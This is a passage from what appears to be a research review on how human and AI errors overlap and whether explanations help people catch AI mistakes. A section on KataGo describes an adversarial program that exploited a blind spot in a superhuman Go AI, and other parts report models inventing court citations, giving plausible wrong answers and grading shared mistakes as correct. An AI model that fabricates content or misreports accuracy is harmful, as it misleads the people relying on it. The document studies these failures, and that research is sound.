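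κ cannot reach 1 when the person and the AI differ in accuracy. If a person is right on 60% of items and an AI on 95%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the person also misses every item the AI misses. If the AI is always right, κ is 0, although the person has nothing to correct. A low κ between a person and a much better AI is therefore no evidence that the person has much to contribute. With accuracies of 60% and 95%, a κ of 0 means that the person is right and the AI wrong on only 3% of items.

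The other problem is noise. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval around a κ of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide. Many published comparisons used fewer trials and gave no interval.

### Image recognition

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to convolutional neural networks, the standard image recognisers of the 2010s. One of their tests used 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People's errors were fairly consistent with each other's (κ = 0.33). ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a κ of only 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the texture images or on line drawings.

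People were more accurate than the networks in those experiments, but that is no longer generally true. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six kinds of distortion unlikely to appear in any training data, such as rebuilding a picture out of small tiles that are themselves pictures. They tested 19 people in a laboratory and 58 vision models on the distorted images, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on most distortions, but the models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that vision models have become better without becoming more human-like, and suspect that the models use cues such as background pixels.

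Some of that low consistency may come from the upper limit on κ. But when Klein and colleagues recalculated influential earlier results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines remained. The differences between models often disappeared, so rankings of which network is "most human" deserve little weight.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an older set of distorted images after sorting the distortions by how hard people found them. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images as each other. Almost every model was less consistent with people than people were with one another, including vision transformers, which were often the more accurate models. CLIP and BLIP, which link images to text but are not current chatbots, came closest to people. Yet when a person and a model both failed, several models gave the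 same wrong label nearly as often as a second person would, possibly because a blurred outline can look like the same wrong object to both.

This is encouraging for human-AI teams. On the images that one human reader gets wrong, an AI is likely to be right more often than a second human reader with the same overall accuracy.

### Reasoning

Language models also differ from people on reasoning tasks, but more in which problems they get wrong than in how they get them wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers had answers from over 1,700 people and collected answers from two open models, one of them at three levels of reasoning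 effort. On a single attempt, people were right about 60% of the time, while the models ranged from 25% to 81%.

How hard a puzzle was for people was only weakly related to how hard it was for the models. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. The second range exaggerates how alike different AI systems are, because three of the four configurations are the same model.

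LeGris and colleagues then looked at what the errors consisted of. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and the researchers kept any changed program that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the human errors and a slightly larger share of the machine errors. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Basing the rule on the wrong property, as in this case, was the most common kind of mistake for people and for every model configuration.

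They also trained classifiers to use these programs to tell whether a person or a machine had made an error. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers' AUC was between 0.57 and 0.63, which is not reliably better than guessing. The classifiers saw only crude features and only the errors that the method could reproduce, but the result is still some evidence against the idea of AI-specific errors. The models were often wrong where people were right, so people could have corrected them, but the models' errors looked like human ones. Someone checking such an answer would have to notice an error of a kind she might well have made herself.

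Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found a closer match on everyday situations. They asked 142 people and 46 language models to choose the likelier of two ways to complete a short scenario. People were right 71% of the time. The model whose results best matched theirs, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time, and its performance across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89. GPT-5.2 (87%) and DeepSeek-R1 (90%) were more accurate and less like people. These two models do not necessarily leave a person more to correct, because they also make fewer errors. If GPT-5.2's errors were independent of people's, an average participant would be right and GPT-5.2 wrong on about 9% of the questions.

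*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared models with people on six tests of chart reading and found that the models' error patterns were reliably distinguishable from people's. The model closest to people was GPT-4V, which is now several generations old.

### Kinds of error

Some human errors have no obvious counterpart in an AI. People get tired, and participants in long experiments may make more mistakes towards the end. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the images for each participant, because otherwise people would appear to find the same images hard merely because they came last. People also have lapses. Li and colleagues' participants had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could have clicked the wrong one by accident. Errors like these need not depend on how difficult the case is, and an AI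 that does not tire could catch them.

AI can show some of the same biases as people. One is anchoring, in which a doctor who has settled on a first diagnosis may discount later evidence against it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes the same fault in language models. Reviewers found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations, and the most common were anchoring and two ways of ending the search for a diagnosis too early. The reviewers used a list of error types adapted from work on human clinicians, so they were more likely to notice errors that doctors also make.

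Three kinds of AI failure come up repeatedly. A model may get a simple sum wrong even though it can solve much harder problems. It may change its answer when the wording of a question changes slightly. It may also make things up in fluent prose. In 2023, for example, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

Sensitivity to wording is a poor example of an AI-specific error because people show it too. In one of Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. People and models both answer this correctly. If the soup is on the table instead, and so gets colder, both often answer incorrectly. When a second group of people saw questions they had already got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even defended them, so inattention doesn't explain the errors. Inventing information seems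 more distinctive of AI, but its frequency depends on the task. Reviewers rarely found it in the clinical evaluations, where the models worked from patient information they were given.

### Whether AI errors follow human difficulty

People naturally check hard cases more carefully than easy ones. This works with an AI only if the AI fails mainly on cases that people find hard.

Zhou and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models did better on items that people found easier, but they were not reliable enough at any level of difficulty for users to stop checking. Newer models also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, so users may miss even a mistake on an easy item.

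Vafa and colleagues, also in 2024, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked how they thought it would do on another. People's expectations often did not match the model's performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one, because its successes led people to trust it with questions that it then got wrong.

The models in both studies are old, but newer measurements support the same conclusion. LeGris and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 on puzzles, so human difficulty only weakly predicts where current reasoning models fail. The everyday scenarios are a partial exception, because some models struggled with the same types of question as people did. But the strongest models, which people are most likely to want advice from, matched people less well.

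Models also have trouble judging what people find hard. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), Brant and colleagues compared ten language models with results from a Brazilian national test of 1,031 items and found that the models systematically underestimated the difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a similar tendency in GPT-5.4 on a reading and writing test, where the older GPT-4.1 made the most accurate predictions. Misjudging difficulty is different from answering incorrectly, but it affects a team because an AI that rates a hard question as easy has no basis for warning its partner to be careful.

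### Errors that AI systems share

Using a second AI to catch an AI's mistakes is often cheaper than using a person. How many mistakes it would catch depends on how often the two AIs make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to about 12,000. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

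Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would tend to choose the same ones too. The figures also don't include how often both models are wrong at the same time. But they show a danger in using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade others against its own answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

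In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports that models' errors match even more closely in forecasting. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he gives for human forecasters. He concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

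The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the same outcome enters both models' errors and pushes the correlation up. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions of which 40% turn out "yes". The variance of the outcome is 0.24 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so the forecasters' errors would correlate at 0.24 / 0.28, or about 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The human figure doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from earlier research on different questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

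Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, largely avoid this problem. They asked 15 open models for rough estimates of various quantities. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that common trend, the errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Pooling thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy helped somewhat more, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. When copies of a model debated, their answers converged but the error they shared remained, so a user could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. The models were fairly small, and the study included no people.

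The safety-judgment experiment did include both, and the errors of people and a model correlated at 0.41, against 0.60 between two models. For partners this close in accuracy, κ is almost the same as the correlation, so the table above roughly shows the consequences. The person can correct the AI on 12.7% of cases, but a second AI as accurate as she is, with a κ of 0.6, could correct it on only 7.8%. The second AI would have to be right on about 74% of cases to match the person's 12.7%.

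A second AI may therefore add less than a person, but a sufficiently better one can make up for the overlap in errors. Byun and Wilder found that people's errors on forecasts also correlate positively with a model's. A partner's value depends on the share of the first AI's errors that the partner would get right, which developers can measure for a person and a second model on the same test set.

### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

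KataGo plays Go far better than any human professional, but it can make errors that a competent amateur would notice. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat it. The program let KataGo form a ring around a group of the program's stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program itself, which was poor at ordinary Go. After studying the program's games, amateurs used the same method to defeat KataGo without a computer's help during play.

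The weakness has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Researchers also tried training it repeatedly against new attacks and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat each of them.

A comparison based on ordinary games would have shown almost no positions where only the amateur is right. The share of such positions always depends on which cases the researchers sample. An average over typical cases can hide a weakness that matters when an opponent looks for it, or when the AI meets conditions that were rare in the test.

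Yet amateurs learned to exploit the ring only after another program had discovered it. A person who had often seen KataGo make puzzling moves that turned out well might have assumed that its neglect of the ring would turn out well too.

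## Experiments: explaining a classifier's recommendation

People and AI systems make partly different errors, so a person who receives an AI's advice has a chance to correct some of its mistakes. To learn whether explanations help people find these mistakes, researchers have to show people the advice and observe how they use it. Many of these experiments use a classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a few categories, such as genuine and fake reviews. The classifier recommends a category, and the explanation typically highlights the words or features that most influenced the recommendation.

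### Early experiments in which explanations raised accuracy

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. A simple classifier was right 87.0% of the time. Seeing its prediction raised people's accuracy to 61.9%. Accuracy rose to 69.7% when they saw the prediction with the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one, and to 72.5% when they instead saw the prediction with the ten most influential words shaded.

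Two other groups in the experiment cast doubt on whether these gains show that explanations work. One saw the verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate, but no explanation, and it had the highest accuracy of all, at 74.6%. Another saw words shaded at random. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data and estimated that the real shading raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the random shading by 7. Random shading can't reveal when the AI is wrong, so it must have helped in some other way.

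The most likely way is persuasion. As the theory section showed, an explanation that only persuades changes accuracy by δ(R − Ω), the rise in acceptance times the AI's lead over the person. Here the lead was 35.9 points, so getting people to accept an extra 10% of the advice that contradicted them would add about 3.6 points, even if they learned nothing about when to trust it.

People who saw real shading followed the AI on 78.7% of the reviews. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they followed it on about 79% of the reviews it got right and 74% of those it got wrong (a calculation made here, not in the paper), so they could barely tell the two apart. They followed the AI more often than people who saw random shading (73.4%), so the real shading may have conveyed something. But when the AI is so much more accurate than the people, any extra agreement raises their accuracy.

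Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same problem across the literature. They collected studies in which explanations had improved human decisions and compared each team with the AI working alone. These are the studies with figures on a familiar scale:

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
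| Deceptive hotel reviews, later experiment | accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income above $50,000 | accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Low blood oxygen | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Apartment prices | average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The AI alone beat every team. (The 74.6% in the first row is from Lai and Tan's group that saw the AI's accuracy but no explanation. The best group with an explanation scored lower.) The teams beat unassisted people, so the studies show augmentation. But they cannot show that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes, because anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have produced the same improvement.

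### An experiment with equally accurate partners

Bansal and colleagues therefore measured how accurate people were on a task and then picked items on which the AI was about equally accurate. Merely persuading people to follow the AI would then barely change the team's accuracy, so an explanation could raise it noticeably only by helping people tell right advice from wrong.

They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two of them, participants decided whether each of 50 reviews, of beers or of books, was mostly positive or mostly negative, and the AI was right on 84% of the items. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 65% of those, and people in a pilot study on 67%. About 100 people completed each of these conditions:

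- People worked alone.
- They saw the AI's answer and its confidence score.
- They also saw an explanation of that answer.
- They saw explanations for the AI's two likeliest answers, so that the second worked as a counter-argument.
- They saw an "adaptive" explanation, which covered only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and the two likeliest answers when it was low.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted phrases that LIME selected. In an additional version of the adaptive condition, a researcher chose the phrases by hand. A researcher also wrote all the explanations for the LSAT questions, with the help of a test-preparation book, because no automatic method gave usable ones.

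The payment discouraged people from simply copying the AI. On the reviews, they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 84% and earned neither bonus. Copying the AI was enough to earn the LSAT bonuses at 30% and 50%, but not the largest, at 85%. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, lists ten studies that gave this kind of feedback.

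On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. In all three tasks, every team that used the AI achieved complementarity, and no explanation improved accuracy significantly over the confidence score. Compared with people working alone, those given the AI's answer and confidence score were 20.1% more accurate in relative terms on the LSAT questions, but only 2.2% more accurate on the book reviews.

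A null result can simply mean that an experiment was too small to detect anything. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis makes that unlikely for the reviews. They estimated how much each explanation changed accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Two likeliest answers | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
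| Adaptive, AI's highlights | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Adaptive, chosen by a researcher | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The data are consistent with a gain of at most about two points, and explaining both answers on the beer reviews probably did some harm.

### Right and wrong advice

The averages hide two effects that roughly cancelled. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and LSAT questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its advice in both cases. These explanations were close to what the theory section called merely persuasive.

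On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence score alone on the items the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes and, after a few of them, learned to rely on the AI less. One participant reported giving up on the AI's advice after two wrong answers. But Bansal and colleagues also describe the AI's errors as overlapping with people's more on the book reviews than on the other tasks. That fits poorly with the idea that people found the errors easy to spot, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

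Adaptive explanations were meant to keep the benefit of explanations when the advice was right and remove the harm when it was wrong. They partly changed behaviour as intended, since people agreed less often with low-confidence answers, but people's overall accuracy did not improve. Most low-confidence answers were correct, so a general suspicion of them was not much use.

The paper's counts may also explain why explanations added so little to the confidence score. The AI made eight errors on the 50 beer reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. (The split was the same for the books.) It was right on 24 of the other 25. A participant who copied the AI on that confident half and answered the rest herself, at people's average accuracy of 82%, would get 20 or 21 of the remaining 25 right. Her total would be about 89%, the same as the team with confidence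 scores achieved. People probably found the low-confidence reviews harder than average, so the rule would do somewhat worse in practice. Bansal and colleagues don't give this interpretation, but if it is right, participants could already tell from the score where most of the AI's errors were likely to be. Explanations could have helped further by showing which seven of the 25 low-confidence answers were wrong, but they did not.

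Participants' own accounts are consistent with this. After the experiment, the researchers classified a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Of the 138 people who said they had used the explanations, only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to read faster. More people called the AI's help useful when it came with the hand-picked adaptive explanations than with the confidence score alone (70% against 57% on the beer reviews), although their decisions were no more accurate.

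### Confidence on its own, explanation on its own

Bansal and colleagues always showed the confidence score, so their experiment did not measure the effect of an explanation without it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested the two separately in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. In each of 40 cases, participants saw eight facts about a person from 1994 census data, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence, so that the AI was often unsure.

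In the first experiment, with 72 people, those who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its prediction more often when the score was above 80%. Those who didn't see the score switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The score therefore helped people judge when to trust the AI, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between people's errors and the AI's. People were right on 65% of cases and the AI on 75%, and the AI was the better predictor at every level of its confidence, so someone who correctly doubted it had no better prediction to use instead. Giving some participants a fact the AI lacked, the person's marital status, made no difference either. Although this was the most useful of the eight facts, the AI lost only about one point of accuracy without it, so knowing it added very little.

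The second experiment replaced the score with a bar chart of how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. People who saw the chart switched at about the same rate at every confidence level, as if they had received no extra information, and their accuracy did not improve. This is weak evidence on its own. Only nine people took part, and Zhang and colleagues compared them with groups of nine from the earlier experiment, so the comparison could easily have missed a useful effect on accuracy.

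The confidence score can itself be wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which studied several ways of telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses, reports that people followed incorrect advice more often when the AI was overconfident than when its confidence was calibrated. Bansal and colleagues had to recalibrate their classifier's scores on the reviews before showing the scores to anyone. If they had used the original scores, the explanations might have looked better by comparison.

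### A model that people understood

A highlighted word shows what the AI responded to but doesn't necessarily let anyone predict what the AI would do in another case. So one could object that none of these experiments made the AI intelligible in the sense defined at the start. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) made a model intelligible in that sense and checked that they had succeeded.

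In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple formula. Some could see the formula and others saw only its prediction. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. On the apartments used for the main comparisons, all versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

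In the first experiment, 1,250 participants had to guess what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. The model was thus more intelligible to them by the simulation test, which is stricter than Weld and Bansal's "what if" test. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate.

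The researchers then showed all participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Participants who could see the formula could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

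The last two experiments examined why. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the price, and seeing the formula made no difference to those who were warned. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers probably distracted people from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula may also have stuck too closely to the model's price because they had just worked it out.

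The harm therefore depends on presentation and can be avoided. More important for the argument about explanations, seeing the formula did not help people detect the mistake in any of the four experiments. This finding is based on a few unusual apartments, and the participants were not estate agents. The researchers who found the asthma error in the pneumonia model were looking for faults, whereas these participants were trying to price an apartment, and the formula gave them one more thing to attend to.

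### Newer experiments

Bansal and colleagues did not record people's first answers, so their results do not give the correction rate s and the adoption rate t. Schemmer and colleagues used their measure in an experiment with 200 participants to test how explanations affect each side of reliance.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured the same two rates for different kinds of explanation. People who saw similar examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only highlighted features. That rate alone would have made examples look helpful, but people who saw them also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation, with a correction rate 1.0% to 24.6% lower. The intervals are wide and the two comparisons use different baselines, but t went up and s went down, as expected if explanations persuade people.

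None of the newer studies exactly repeats the 2021 experiment, but their results point in the same direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When most of the advice is right, a general rise in agreement counts as more appropriate reliance, which is presumably what happened here.

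*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. Their accuracy was far below the 76% that the researchers had quoted for the AI, so most of the loss came from following the AI too little. Participants who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their answer again, which could hide some benefit of the explanation but would not account for their higher confidence.

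Results in the wider literature are more mixed than these examples. *In Search of Verifiability* notes that some studies found complementarity with explanations, but that explanations that rate feature importance rarely produced it. It also notes that many studies found that explanations made people's reliance on the AI less appropriate.

### Crowd workers, easy tasks and poor highlights

Most of these participants were crowd workers earning a few dollars, but they were paying enough attention for an explanation to have had an effect. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the same kind of workers did better than both the AI and unassisted people. In Zhang and colleagues' study they responded sensibly to confidence scores, and in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' they learned to use the formula. If they had been careless, we could have learned little about other people from these experiments.

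A better objection is that the participants weren't experts. A cardiologist may recognise a bad reason for a diagnosis that a layperson would miss. Bansal and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to experts in fields such as medicine, and experiments with crowd workers can't show whether they do. The objection applies less to the beer and book reviews, since anyone who reads English can judge whether a highlighted phrase is praise.

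That fact suggests that the tasks may have been too easy. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer gives no new information to an ideal reasoner who can already see both. It can help real people only by drawing their attention to something in the case that they would have missed or misused. Guo and colleagues then estimated how much information the explanations could add to what people's unaided decisions already reflected. The explanations could add almost nothing for the sentiment reviews, and Guo and colleagues say that doing this calculation beforehand would have predicted the null result. The explanations could add much more for the deceptive hotel reviews, which people judged little better than by guessing.

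The easy tasks probably explain part of the null result on reviews. They don't explain why explanations did no better on the LSAT questions, which took people about a minute each and which they often got wrong. They also don't explain the result on hotel reviews, where the task was hard and the explanations contained useful information, yet random shading gave people most of the same benefit.

Poor highlights, the remaining possible explanation, are unlikely to be the main problem. Participants in the pilot study for the 2021 experiment complained that some highlights made no sense, so the experiment also included hand-picked ones, but these did no better than the AI's.

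But the hand-made explanations were a narrow test of quality. For each review, a researcher picked a short, convincing phrase in favour of each answer. For each LSAT question, the researcher wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and matched the arguments in tone and length. A participant who received wrong advice therefore saw a good case for it. The explanations also came from a person who had no part in producing the AI's answer, so they could not reveal a flaw in how the AI had reached it. The second premise of the argument for explanations is that an explanation should look different when the AI is wrong, and this premise did not hold here because the researchers wrote the explanations to look equally good either way. Bansal and colleagues drew a similar lesson and recommended explanations that inform people rather than convince them.

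## Experiments: explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, offers a reason for these disappointing results. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, but someone deciding a single case needs to check whether the answer is correct with less effort than solving the problem would take. Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce complementarity only to the extent that they make this possible.

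### A maze and a film review

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. If the line crosses no wall, the answer is right, however unreliable the AI is in general.

Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person using the AI can find that out only by reading the rest of the review, which is the task she wanted help with.

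Highlighting is not the problem in itself. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, that sentence settles the matter. (A chatbot's link to a source can allow the same kind of check.)

Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take exponential time, but checking one only requires looking at each link. The maze also fits Guo and colleagues' point that an explanation gives an ideal reasoner no new information. A tireless person could work out the path from the maze alone, but drawing it for her saves her the search.

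With a perfect check, the correction and adoption rates are both 1 and the team reaches oracle accuracy. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who accepts its right answers and otherwise decides for herself improves from 80% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Someone who is right half the time alone improves to 55%. (The calculation assumes that the AI is no more likely to be right on images that the person finds easy.)

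Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. Even if the AI found the exit of a maze by some other method and drew the path afterwards, the path would be just as easy to check.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not achieve complementarity. In three others, including Bansal and colleagues' two kinds of task, people achieved it both with explanations and with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The remaining five all showed complementarity, and they are the only tasks that Fok and Weld classify as allowing verification. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, after other researchers had published the results. Two of the five also used interactive explanations,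 which might have helped for another reason.

Many checks can show that an explanation is wrong without showing whether the answer is wrong. If the line an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but another path may exist. Similarly, if an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious, but the diagnosis could still be right. She has to read the scan from scratch to find out.

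### Whether checking is worth the effort

Fok and Weld's maze example resembles an earlier set of experiments, which tested a theory of how people decide whether to check the AI's advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice rather than an inevitable bias. In this theory, a person can accept the advice, solve the problem herself, or check the advice, perhaps using an explanation. Accepting takes no effort but fails whenever the AI is wrong. She weighs the effort of each option against the value of a right answer, not necessarily consciously, and picks the best.

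Some invented numbers show what this implies. Let a right answer be worth 50 cents to her, and let the AI be right 80% of the time. Solving a hard maze costs her 20 cents' worth of effort and an easy one 5 cents' worth, and she always succeeds. Checking a path costs 2 cents if the AI draws it and 10 cents if the AI lists the turns in words. If the check fails, she solves the maze herself. The table gives the expected value of each option, in cents:

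| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, drawn path | 40 | 30 | 44 |
| Hard maze, path in words | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Easy maze, drawn path | 40 | 45 | 47 |
| Hard maze, drawn path, right answer worth 10 cents | 8 | −10 | 4 |

Without an explanation, she has only the first two options. In the hard maze she would otherwise accept the advice, but the drawn path changes her mind. The path in words does not, because it takes too long to follow. In the easy maze she would have solved it herself anyway, so the drawn path saves her effort but doesn't reduce over-reliance. When a right answer is worth little, she doesn't bother to check.

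By the same arithmetic, a more accurate AI system may give people less reason to check its answers. If this one were right 95% of the time, accepting its advice in the hard maze would be worth 47.5 cents, and checking it would be worth 47 cents. She would stop checking and miss every remaining error.

### Five maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory on 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, on a grid of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could always find evidence of the mistake. During training, but not afterwards, participants learned whether their answers were right.

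The studies measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. These are the main effects, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean that over-reliance fell:

| Change | Mazes | Fall in over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn path instead of no explanation | easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Drawn path instead of no explanation | medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
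| Drawn path instead of no explanation | hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawn path instead of no explanation, with bonuses | hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |
| Drawn path instead of path in words | medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Drawn path instead of path in words | hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent | hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. If they are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were almost six times as high without the drawn path.

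The results mostly fit the theory. The drawn path made a clear difference in hard mazes but no measurable difference in easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in medium mazes but didn't find one. The most informative comparison is between the drawn path and the path in words, because both gave the same route and differed only in how hard they were to check. The path in words was no better than no explanation.

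In an unplanned analysis, the drawn path also made people more accurate in hard mazes. People accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions, so persuasion cannot explain the improvement.

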